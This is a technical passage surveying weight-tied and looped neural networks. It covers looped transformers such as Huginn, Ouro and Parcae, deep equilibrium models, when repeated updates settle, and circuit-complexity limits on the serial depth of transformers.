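Residual networks with tied weights were hard to train at first. Jastrzębski and colleagues gave the first four blocks in each stage of a 110-layer network their own weights and tied the weights of the rest. The tied network fitted the training images less well than the untied 110-layer network, and it did worse on new images than an untied 38-layer network with about as many parameters. Applying the same randomly initialized block repeatedly made the activations explode before training began, as in the linear loop with a factor above 1.

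Using separate batch normalization for each step, with smaller initial scales, largely fixed this. The tied network's test error on CIFAR-10 was then 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for the untied 110-layer network, which has three times as many parameters. Repeating layers reduced the error slightly with almost no additional parameters, but using distinct layers reduced it more.

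Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, made the comparison more broadly, training fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on four image datasets. For every depth, they trained one version with distinct middle layers and another that repeated a single module instead. The two versions had almost the same accuracy at each depth, even where accuracy did not rise steadily with depth. On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer residual network with a repeated module and 12 million parameters did about as well as one with distinct layers and 31 million.

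They found the same with mazes, where the network has to mark the shortest path from start to end and gets credit only if every pixel is right. Deeper networks generally solved more mazes, and repeating networks solved almost exactly as many as untied ones of the same depth, from 8 to 44 layers. Images constructed to activate particular filters also looked similar in the two kinds of network, with early layers or passes responding to simple patterns and later ones to more complex patterns.

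Repeating networks were less accurate in some comparisons. With batch normalization, which needed separate layers for each repetition, a repeating network reached 93.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an 18-layer residual network with three times as many parameters reached 94.69%. On ImageNet, sharing weights among layers of matching shape in a 50-layer network reduced accuracy from 76.48% to 75.13%.

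Lippl and colleagues found a clearer cost. Instead of choosing between tied and untied weights, they varied the degree of sharing with a method called soft gradient coupling. If $\Delta_t$ is the gradient for block $t$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average over all blocks in the stage, block $t$ follows

$$\tilde\Delta_t = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_t + \lambda\,\bar\Delta$$

The blocks learn independently when $\lambda = 0$ and, since they start with the same weights, stay identical when $\lambda = 1$. For values in between, the difference between two blocks' gradients is scaled by $1-\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.9$ the blocks drift apart about ten times more slowly. Unlike strict tying, these intermediate values leave every untied solution reachable and only make similar blocks easier to find.

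Stronger coupling generally made the networks reach their result earlier and diverge less when the last block was applied repeatedly, although full tying broke this trend. Stronger coupling also consistently raised the error on CIFAR-10 and on Digitclutter, a task with overlapping digits on which recurrent networks had previously done well. Differences between blocks evidently helped the networks.

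They also forced the networks to converge by limiting how strongly each block could amplify a difference. The Divergence Index fell almost to zero, but the error rose in nearly every case. Among these convergent networks, more sharing did not raise the error further. Lippl and colleagues caution that other tasks or architectures might still benefit from convergence.

The size of the state helps explain why these studies differ. Lippl and colleagues used narrow networks with 8 to 64 channels in the first stage, and partial coupling hurt performance less in the wider ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues used far larger residual networks. Their 15-layer version had three blocks, and untying two of them added 19 million parameters, so one block had about 9.5 million. That is more than five times as many as the whole 110-layer network of Jastrzębski and colleagues.

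Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, measured the effect of width directly. They trained two kinds of vision transformer from scratch on ImageNet, an ordinary version and one that repeats a single block. The repeating version runs its block as many times as the ordinary one has layers, so both require the same amount of computation.

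| Width of the state | Layers or steps | Accuracy, distinct layers | Accuracy, one block | Parameters in millions, distinct and one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 78.2% | 68.1% | 22.0 and 2.5 |
| 768 | 12 | 78.9% | 77.9% | 86.6 and 8.6 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.8% | 80.5% | 304.3 and 14.6 |

The gap between tied and untied models shrinks from ten points to 0.3 as the state gets wider. For the narrow model, adding repetitions or attention heads didn't close the gap, but adding distinct blocks did. Two blocks run six times each reached 72.9%, four run three times reached 76.4%, and six run twice reached 78.1%, almost as much as 12 distinct layers.

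These blocks did not need a step number, since adding a learned signal for each step raised the middle model's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%. The repeated block still did different work at different steps. Classification accuracy stayed low for about six steps and then rose sharply, while the attention head that best located the object was most accurate around the middle steps. Images constructed to activate a given neuron showed simple textures at early steps and more structured patterns at late ones.

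Byra and colleagues confirmed this by splitting the block's weight matrices into components, ranking the components by importance at each step, and removing some of them. When they removed 60% of the components from the matrix that computes attention values, accuracy was about 54% if the choice of components could differ between steps, but about 23% if it had to be the same throughout. Accuracy also fell further when they shuffled the step-specific choices among the steps. So a network that repeats one function can still pass through distinct stages. The stages seen in ordinary networks are therefore compatible with repetition, but they don't show that it happens.

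### Adding a loop to a finished model

A developer can also add a loop to a pretrained language model and let further training adapt the weights to it. Sukthanker and Cameron asked whether this is worth the extra computation. Running $m$ of a model's $N$ layers a second time multiplies the computation per token by about $(N+m)/N$, which was 1.25 to 1.29 in their models. They compared each looped model with a copy that had the same training without the loop, and then with a model without a loop that put the same amount of computation to its best use, such as generating longer answers.

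They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters while training turned them into reasoning models. After a short round of training, average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 was:

| Parameters | Twin without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model's gain was significant, and it appeared in all four training runs with different random seeds. Part of the gain came from finishing more answers, because small models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens, and the loop reduced this. A rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the limit raised the twin's score from 44% to 54%, which is more than the loop achieved alone. When both models used this rule, the looped model still scored 57.3% to the twin's 54.8% at equal computation, so the loop did more than help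 the model finish.

The larger models had room to improve. On a wider set of benchmarks with harder math and science questions, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 7.9 points above the 4-billion one. From this difference, Sukthanker and Cameron estimate that a loop would have to add about 2.5 points to the 4-billion model's score to be worth its computation, but the measured effect was 0.0 ± 1.1 points. They don't know why only the smallest model benefits. For a developer with enough memory, a larger model is the better choice anyway, since the 4-billion model without a loop scored far higher than the looped 0.8-billion model and took only 1.4 times as long per token.

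All of these loops had little training, at most 5.2 billion tokens. Successful conversions of existing models have used tens of billions, and models pretrained with loops have used hundreds of billions or more. In the 5.2-billion-token run, the looped 0.8-billion-parameter model predicted held-out text slightly better than its twin after about 0.5 billion tokens, but it never caught up with a twin trained with the same amount of computation.

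Sukthanker and Cameron also trained small language models of about 113 million parameters from scratch. The model without a loop had a loss of 3.308, and looping it without further training lowered the loss only to 3.306. A model trained with the loop from the start reached 3.289, while a model that used the same amount of computation for additional distinct layers reached 3.268. Repeating layers thus gave about half the improvement of adding new ones, and only when the network had been trained with the repetition.

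## Networks built to repeat a block, and when repetition settles

Looped transformers pass their hidden state through one block of layers several times, with the same weights each time, in both training and use. The better of Sukthanker and Cameron's small looped models was trained with this kind of repetition. Because looped transformers are recurrent by design, unlike ordinary residual networks, they show what happens when a network repeats a learned step.

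### How a looped transformer runs

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe the design of their model Huginn in three stages:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, d, \qquad p = C(s_d)$$

Two opening layers $P$ turn the text $x$ into a representation $e$. The loop starts from a random state $s_0$ and makes $d$ passes through the shared four-layer block $R$. Two closing layers $C$ turn the last state into probabilities for the next token. Huginn has eight distinct layers, but with 32 passes the text goes through 2 + 4 · 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

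The block receives $e$ again on every pass, and a learned matrix merges it with the current state. If the input set only the starting state, its effect could disappear as the loop settled. The update $0.5h + 1$ settles at 2 whether it starts from 0 or from 10, so a loop like this would give the same answer to every question. In the inference loop from earlier, the measurement $x$ enters every correction, and the loop settles at $x/1.5$ from any start. Geiping and colleagues chose a random starting state to train a loop whose result doesn't depend on where it begins.

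The loop also needs a rule for stopping. The simplest is a fixed number of passes. Huginn can also stop when the predicted probabilities barely change from one pass to the next. Ouro, a family of looped models by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, has a learned exit gate. After pass $t$, the gate computes from the state a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there, given that the loop has not stopped before. The probability of having stopped by pass $n$ is then

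$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

and the loop ends at the first pass where this exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. For example, if the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 on the first three passes, the cumulative probabilities are 0.10, 0.46 and 0.78. With a threshold of 0.5, the model stops after the third pass.

An exit gate does not necessarily save time. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), reports that the released Ouro code uses the threshold only to choose which pass supplies the answer and still runs all the remaining passes.

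### Universal Transformers and deep equilibrium models

Before these models, the Universal Transformer (2018) applied a single block repeatedly and let the number of passes vary. In *LoopFormer*, Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026) credit it with showing that such a loop can match the representational capacity of a deep stack of distinct layers.

*Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) took repetition to its limit by defining the network's output as the fixed point of its block, the state $z^*$ with

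$$z^* = f(z^*, x; w)$$

To find this state, the network can use a root-finding algorithm, which needs fewer evaluations than plain repetition. Training is the harder part, because backpropagation through time would have to store the state after every pass. Deep equilibrium models avoid this by differentiating the equation itself. A small change in the weights $w$ alters $z^*$ directly through $f$, and this alteration then feeds back through the first argument of $f$. If $J$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to the state, then

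$$\frac{dz^*}{dw} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + J\,\frac{dz^*}{dw}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dz^*}{dw} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}$$

Everything on the right side depends only on the fixed point, so training needs the same amount of memory whether the solver took 5 steps or 500.

The inference loop is $z_{t+1} = a z_t + 0.3x$ with $a = 0.55$, and for $x = 3$ its fixed point is $z^* = 0.9/0.45 = 2$. The direct effect of $a$ on one step is $z^* = 2$, and the derivative of a step with respect to $z$ is $J = 0.55$, so the full derivative of the fixed point with respect to $a$ is $2/0.45 \approx 4.4$. Raising $a$ to 0.56 moves the fixed point to about 2.045, which approximately matches this derivative. Some later models skip the factor $(I - J)^{-1}$ to save computation. Here they would use 2 instead of 4.4, which has the right sign but is too small.

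The derivation requires a fixed point, and training can make it harder to find. In tests reported in *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026), a deep equilibrium model needed many more solver steps late in training.

### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters. The looped block has about 1.5 billion, the opening and closing layers together have about the same number, and the embedding has 0.5 billion. Geiping and colleagues trained it on 800 billion tokens, weighted toward code and mathematics. They drew the number of passes at random for each training step, with a mean of 32, so that the model would work at different depths. To save memory, they backpropagated only through the last eight passes.

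With 32 passes, Huginn does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. The survey by Le and colleagues gives its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation for a short text, and its speed in a separate benchmark:

| Passes | Accuracy on HellaSwag | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.54% | 726 |
| 16 | 64.67% | 380 |
| 32 | 65.21% | 201 |

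Going from 16 to 32 passes nearly halves the speed and gains half a point. Geiping and colleagues found that tasks requiring more reasoning, such as school math, benefit from more passes than this.

Ouro has no separate opening or closing layers and loops its whole stack four times. The text enters only at the start, as in the recurrence of Liao and Poggio. Zhu and colleagues trained models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn received. On most benchmarks, these models match ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

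Training the exit gate caused a feedback problem. The training loss averages the losses after each pass, weighted by the gate's exit probabilities. Later passes usually predict a little better, so gradient descent shifts weight toward them. Those passes then receive more training and improve further, so their weight keeps growing until the gate always selects the last pass. Zhu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probabilities over several passes.

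In a second stage they freeze the language model and train only the gate, which learns to continue when another pass would lower the loss by more than 0.005. The target is a soft probability of continuing, however, and their formula still sets it to about 0.44 when another pass brings no improvement.

The comparison with larger models counts only stored parameters. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters use 10.4 billion parameters' worth of computation, more than a single pass through an 8-billion-parameter model. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that Ouro-2.6B uses 2.63 times as much computation per token as Qwen3-4B, a model without a loop. Looping doesn't always save memory either. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that standard implementations store separate keys and values for every layer on every pass, so the memory they take up grows with the number of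 passes.

Huginn and Ouro differ in size, training data and design, so their scores don't show which design is better. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained both designs from scratch under equal conditions, using 336 billion tokens. Each looped model stores 28 layers and executes 112. The Ouro design runs all 28 layers four times, while the Huginn design runs 12 middle layers eight times between eight opening and eight closing layers. The table shows the Huginn design before the researchers added re-injection, along with two ordinary models. MATH500 consists of competition math problems and TriviaQA of factual questions.

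| Network | Parameters | MATH500 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 distinct layers, one pass | 0.73 billion | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| 28 layers looped four times | 0.73 billion | 20.8% | 28.5% |
| 12 middle layers looped eight times | 0.73 billion | 32.8% | 28.6% |
| 112 distinct layers, one pass | 2.9 billion | 47.6% | 38.8% |

Looping improved the math score far more than the factual one. This agrees with a controlled experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Repetition can process facts further, but it adds no weights to store them. The model with 112 distinct layers scored higher than both looped models on all ten benchmarks.

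In Huang and colleagues' experiments, re-injecting the input raised scores on code and on tasks with worked examples in the prompt, but it lowered the middle-loop model's MATH500 score by 3.6 points. The random starting state brought no consistent advantage. Even so, the complete Huginn design beat the Ouro design on all ten benchmarks.

### What one repetition is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of a repeated block. They trained 116 models that each execute 20 layers, made up of two opening layers, 16 middle layers and two closing layers. In the ordinary models, the 16 middle layers are distinct. The looped models instead run a block of 8 layers twice, 4 layers four times or 2 layers eight times. At the same width, all of these models need almost the same computation per token.

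They then fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the amount of training text and an effective number of parameters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}$$

$N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters outside the loop, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number inside it, and $r$ is the number of passes. If $\varphi$ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding distinct ones, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. The best fit was $\varphi = 0.46$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

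Schwethelm and colleagues summarize this as each repetition being worth about half a distinct block. Their formula shows that the value depends on the number of passes:

| Passes | Worth in distinct blocks | Average per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 2.60 | 0.33 |

The figure of half a block is therefore an average for about four passes. Going from four passes to eight adds only about 0.18 of a block per extra pass. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary model with a billion.

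The exponent also depends on how the loop is built and trained. Backpropagating through only the later half of the passes lowered it to 0.38, but the loss still improved because the saved computation allowed training on more text. Connecting the passes with two parallel copies of the state, similar to the widened residual stream of DeepSeek-V4, raised the exponent to 0.65, which makes four passes equivalent to about 2.4 blocks instead of 1.9.

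In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of parameters and varied how they divided the training computation between more text and more passes. Their model, also called Parcae, loops the middle third of its layers. With 140 million parameters and little computation, training without looping on more text gave better benchmark scores. With 64 times as much computation, the best model used about ten passes and scored 16.2 on a benchmark suite called Core, against 15.0 without looping. The best number of passes grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the computation.

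These results are compatible. Looping is a good use of extra computation when the number of weights is fixed, because training on ever more text brings diminishing returns. Distinct layers use the same computation better when the model can have more weights. Le and colleagues draw the same distinction in their survey and cite a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues. In that comparison, a 12-layer block run twice predicted text worse than 24 distinct layers but solved more math problems, so a model's prediction loss does not determine all of its skills.

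The Parcae model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on Core, nearly matching the 25.5 of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. But it passes through a third of its layers eight times, so it does roughly twice as much computation per token as the larger model.

### Keeping the state from growing

Looped models are prone to failures in training in which the state grows from pass to pass until the loss jumps. Prairie and colleagues explain this by writing one pass as

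$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + N(h_t, e)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices and $N$ contains the attention and feedforward computations. If we drop $N$, this is the linear system from control theory, and it settles only if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a magnitude below 1. A loop that simply adds the input to the state has $A = I$, so every pass adds $Be$ again and the state keeps growing. Merging the state and the input with a learned matrix, as Huginn does, places no limit on $A$. Prairie and colleagues found that the training runs that failed were those whose eigenvalues had reached 1 or more.

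Parcae makes $A$ diagonal and computes each diagonal entry as the exponential of a negative number, so it always lies between 0 and 1. With this change, training worked at all five learning rates tested. Without it, training worked only at the lowest rate, or at the lowest two when Huginn's type of normalization was added.

The linear analysis identifies a common cause of growth, but it can't guarantee that the whole loop settles. If $A$ is 0.5 and $N$ adds $0.7h$, the state grows by 20% per pass. A bounded state may not settle either. Normalization can keep the state's size constant while it keeps moving, like the point that makes quarter turns around a circle.

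### Which models settle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four trained models for 128 passes on 256 school math problems and measured how far each state was from the state after the last pass. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted into a loop each quickly approached its final state. Ouro drifted throughout and never reached a fixed point.

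When the loop settles, each layer receives the same input on every pass, though the state can still change from layer to layer. Suppose a block has two layers, one that halves the state and one that adds 3. Starting from 0, the state after each pass is 3, then 4.5, 5.25 and so on toward 6. At the fixed point, the first layer turns 6 into 3 and the second turns 3 back into 6. Blayney and colleagues prove that in every loop with a fixed point, each layer has its own fixed point, and the state goes through the same cycle on every pass once it settles. They also prove that each layer's attention pattern must then stop changing, and they observed this in the trained models.

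Within each cycle, the layers do different kinds of work. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In ordinary transformers, this spread follows a characteristic profile from the first layer to the last, and most of the looped models repeat a similar profile on every pass. Ouro's profile resembles those of Llama models, although its developers trained it from scratch as a loop. In the converted Llama, the loop repeats the profile of the original middle layers, while the opening and closing layers keep their old roles. Huginn's profile matched no known ordinary model's, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to its heavy normalization.

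If the layers of an ordinary network worked like an unrolled loop, we might expect a looped model to spread that network's work over its passes. Ouro and Parcae instead go through the whole sequence of stages in each pass. By this measure, an ordinary transformer resembles one pass through a loop more than many. The evidence is limited, since two layers can spread their attention equally widely and still compute different things.

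The design of the loop largely determines whether it can settle. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with several types of normalization. None had a stable fixed point when the input entered only once, but most did when it was re-injected on every pass. Ouro's type of normalization prevented settling even with re-injection. Training could undo these tendencies, but the eigenvalues of $A$ also stayed well below 1 in the trained models, and the largest for the converted Llama had a magnitude of 0.48.

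### Beyond the trained number of passes

A loop can run for any number of passes, but training covers only some of them. Prairie and colleagues ran their Parcae models for up to twice the average number of passes in training. The loss fell quickly at first and leveled off near the trained number, following the curve

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = \mathcal{L}_\infty + Z\,e^{-zT/\mu}$$

where $T$ is the number of passes in use, $\mu$ is the average number in training, and $Z$ and $z$ are fitted constants. Because only the ratio $T/\mu$ matters for the second term, a model trained with eight passes is as far from its limit after four as a model trained with four is after two. The speed of settling therefore comes from training more than from the difficulty of the text. Training with more passes lowers the limit but also makes the model need more passes to get there.

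Ouro gets worse when it runs for many more passes than it was trained with. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, asked Ouro-2.6B to evaluate logical circuits whose answers were true and false equally often. Its accuracy was 53.0% after one pass and 64.2% after the four passes it had trained with, but fell to 58.3% after 32. The decline is slow, so a loop that doesn't settle can remain usable for some time.

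Blayney and colleagues tested whether settling itself keeps predictions good beyond the trained number of passes. They replaced the matrix $A$ in a small Parcae model with a single number and trained versions with values from 0.25 to 1 on at most 16 passes. At 0.25, predictions stayed equally good up to 128 passes. At 1, the state kept growing, predictions got worse beyond 16 passes, and the layers' attention profiles drifted away from those seen in training. This is stronger evidence than comparing Huginn with Ouro, which differ in many other ways.

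Besides settling, repetition requires closing layers that can handle the states they receive. Ouro normalizes its state at the end of each pass. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed this step between passes, accuracy on the circuits fell to zero by the fourth pass, because the model no longer answered with either of the two allowed words. The size of the state had at most doubled, so growth was not the cause. But small models trained from scratch without the step did at least as well as models trained with it, and better beyond the trained number of passes. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that the loop must be the same in use as in training. Ordinary models that Chen and colleagues looped without training had the same problem, because their later layers had learned to work with the state after a single pass.

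In *LoopFormer*, each pass of the block receives its current position in the run, from 0 to 1, and the size of the next step. Training pushes short runs to end in the same state as the full run, so a user can choose any number of passes up to the trained maximum. With three layers and eight passes, the model had a perplexity of 10.28 on held-out text (lower is better), compared with 10.91 for a plain loop and 9.49 for 24 distinct layers. But its update changes from pass to pass, so the model no longer repeats one function. Geiping and colleagues had tried giving Huginn's block the step number but rejected this because the resulting models could not run for more passes than they were trained on.

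### What settling gains and what it costs

Once a loop has settled, every later pass gives the same answer, so a simple stopping rule can save computation on easy tokens. In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) stopped Huginn when its state barely changed between passes. Speed rose from 5.1 to 10.1 tokens per second, while accuracy on school math problems stayed about the same (33.2% before, 33.7% after).

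A loop's steps can keep shrinking without the loop ever settling. For example, steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) found that the steps in their looped models became smaller and pointed in increasingly unrelated directions. Their stopping rule is based on how the step size changes. They report that it worked better than Huginn's rule, which compares successive predictions.

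Predictions can also get worse on the way to the final state. Yu and colleagues found that for about 10–15% of the tokens Huginn generates, the model becomes confident early and then partly revises its prediction. Many of these tokens are numbers or arithmetic signs. When Yu and colleagues replaced such tokens in correct solutions to school math problems, 53% of the solutions became wrong, compared with 31% when they replaced other tokens. Stopping early could therefore make a premature guess final on the tokens where a mistake does the most harm. Yu and colleagues also reduced the final probability of tokens that the model had favored in earlier passes, which raised Huginn's accuracy on the same problems from 33.2% to 36.6%.

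Once a loop settles, it stops making progress. If each pass multiplies all remaining differences by 0.55, as in the inference loop, less than 1% of the original difference is left after eight passes. The other 24 passes of a 32-pass run can then hardly change the result, however difficult the problem, so the computation is effectively much shorter than 32 passes.

Settling does not rule out long computations, but it makes them need more room. The parity loop keeps one bit of state, which changes whenever it reads a 1, so it never settles while the input contains more ones. For four bits $x_1$ to $x_4$, we can instead give each intermediate result its own slot, as in the construction from *Deep Equilibrium Models*:

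$$a' = x_1, \qquad b' = a \oplus x_2, \qquad c' = b \oplus x_3, \qquad d' = c \oplus x_4$$

If the block receives all the bits on every pass, this loop reaches the right answer after four passes and stays there, so extra passes do no harm. However, it needs one slot per bit instead of a single bit of storage. A looped transformer has some of this storage because it keeps a separate state vector for each token. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts models on reasoning tasks.

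### Solving for the end of the loop

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's attractor models make settling the goal of the computation. An ordinary transformer, which they call the backbone, first produces a guess $y_0$ for the final state. A smaller module $g$ then refines it:

$$y_{t+1} = g(y_t, y_0)$$

A solver combines several recent states to jump closer to the fixed point. It stops when one more application of $g$ would change the state by less than a small fraction of its size, rather than after a set number of passes. Training uses the shortcut that drops the factor $(I - J)^{-1}$, so the memory it needs doesn't grow with the number of solver steps.

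Solving for a fixed point can in principle return a state that repeating the update would never reach. For example, the update $2h - 2$ has a fixed point at 2, which a solver can find from the equation $h = 2h - 2$, but repeating the update from any other value moves away from it.

An attractor model with 770 million parameters outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as many tokens. Attractor models also needed up to 31% less training computation than Parcae. The main change from earlier deep equilibrium models is that the solver starts from a complete prediction instead of zeros. The number of solver steps stayed stable late in training.

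During training, the backbone's guess moved closer to the fixed point, even though the model was trained only to predict the next token. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found that they could then remove the solver and use the guess directly with little loss of quality. They call this equilibrium internalization. The backbone is a stack of distinct layers that runs once, so a feedforward network can learn to produce the end state of a loop without running its steps.

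## Serial steps: depth, loops and written reasoning

A single pass can sometimes produce the end state of a loop, as the backbone of an attractor model does. But some computations seem to need many steps that build on each other. The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another.

### Following pointers

Suppose that each number from 1 to 8 points to another one:

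$$1 \to 4 \to 2 \to 7 \to 5 \to 3 \to 8 \to 6 \to 1$$

A network receives this as a table in which entry 1 contains 4, entry 2 contains 7, and so on. It has to start at 1 and follow six pointers, which leads to 8.

One attention layer can follow one pointer, using a construction that Yang and colleagues call index lookup. The query encodes the current number and matches only the key of that number's entry, whose value is the next number. Such a network turns 1 into 4 in its first layer and 4 into 2 in its second. It reaches 8 in its sixth layer, so with only five layers it would stop at 3.

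Composing the table with itself takes fewer layers. Entry 1 contains 4 and entry 4 contains 2, so a single lookup from entry 1 gives the number two hops away. All eight entries can do this at once. Composing the two-hop table with itself then gives the four-hop table:

| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one hop | 4 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
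| After two hops | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| After four hops | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Six hops are two hops plus four. The first layer computes the two-hop table. The second layer uses it to compute the four-hop table and to move the answer from 1 to 2, and the third layer moves the answer from 2 to 8. Doubling the number of hops adds only one layer, so 1,000 hops take ten layers instead of 1,000. However, this method does more work in total, here 18 lookups instead of six.

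The shortcut assumes that every entry can read every other. In a language model, entry 1 cannot read entry 4, which comes later in the text, so the model would need extra positions after the table to hold the composed versions.

Composing is the same operation in every round, so a looped transformer could use one block for all the rounds. But like the parity loop, this loop doesn't refine an estimate, because the two-hop table is not a rough version of the answer 8.

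### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists study serial depth with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. A problem belongs to $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if circuits of constant depth can solve it for every input length $n$, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially in $n$. The gates may have any number of inputs, and some output the majority of their inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that one pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers is such a circuit, provided that each number in the network has on the order of $\log n$ bits. A longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

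Majority gates can count, so some problems need less depth than they seem to. The parity loop reads one bit at a time, but a shallow circuit of these gates can count all the ones in a string at once and check whether the total is odd. If the transformer's precision stays fixed while the text grows, it is limited to a weaker class, $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which provably cannot compute parity.

Counting doesn't help when the order of the steps matters. In a standard test, the input is a list of permutations from the group $A_5$, the 60 even permutations of five objects, and the task is to compose them in order. This problem is complete for $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth grows with $\log n$. A constant-depth solution would therefore give one for every problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, which most theorists consider impossible.

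The pointer task is a special case of graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. In the pointer task, every node has exactly one outgoing link. General graph connectivity is complete for $\mathsf{NL}$, the class of problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. Theorists doubt that constant-depth circuits can solve general graph connectivity, for similar reasons.

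These limits apply to inputs of unlimited length, but a given network can still handle short ones. He and colleagues trained small transformers to compute the running product of $A_5$ elements in one pass. Networks with two layers got the products right for about the first 8 elements, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight layers for about 110. This number nearly doubled with each added layer at first, then grew by a smaller factor per layer.

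A loop with a fixed number of passes has the same limit. Ouro's four passes make its circuit four times as deep, but that depth still doesn't grow with the input.

### Depth that grows with the input

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, let the depth grow with $\log n$ and apply the doubling method to two kinds of problem. One is recognizing regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. Each symbol maps the machine's current state to its next state, so reading a string means composing these maps. Their grouping doesn't affect the result, so a network can repeatedly combine neighbors in pairs. In the parity machine, for example, a 1 flips the state and a 0 keeps it, so the string 1011 gives flip, keep, flip, flip. The first pair combines into a flip and the second into a keep. Together they make a flip, so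 the parity is 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer does this for strings of any length. It repeats a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and adds nine closing layers. If the layers can have different weights, $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough. By this formula, an ordinary 32-layer transformer can recognize any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols. (Their introduction gives 107, which leaves out the rounding.)

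For graph connectivity, their transformer has 17 opening layers, a repeated block of two layers and one closing layer. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if a path of at most $2^\ell$ links leads from $i$ to $j$. Each round computes

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

By the same kind of calculation, 32 layers are enough for graphs with 128 nodes. But the construction needs a blank padding token for every combination of $i$, $k$ and $j$, or about 2.1 million tokens for 128 nodes. The layer count alone therefore makes the task look much easier than it would be for a real model. Pointers need fewer tokens, because each node has one link and the network doesn't have to search for $k$.

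The proofs also assume an idealized transformer. Its attention splits the weight equally among the best matches and ignores everything else, and it uses more bits per number as the input gets longer. Even at logarithmic depth, transformers probably can't solve some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit.

Experiments also show that depth matters. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 elements of $A_5$, and measured how far into the sequence accuracy stayed above 95%. Doubling this length took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven elements. He and colleagues trained networks that needed fewer layers for the same length, so the exact number of extra layers needed to double the length depends on the training setup.

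Loops can do still more when the number of passes grows faster. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) cites a 2023 result by Giannou and colleagues showing that looped transformers can carry out polynomial-time computations.

### The loop through text

For a single token, a language model is a feedforward network. To write a longer text, it reads its own output back:

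$$s_{k+1} = s_k \,\Vert\, \mathrm{TF}(s_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the text so far, $\mathrm{TF}(s_k)$ is the token that the transformer computes from it, and $\Vert$ means appending that token to the text. The weights are the same at every step, so generation is a recurrent computation with the text as its state. Unlike the state of an ordinary recurrent network, the text grows with every step.

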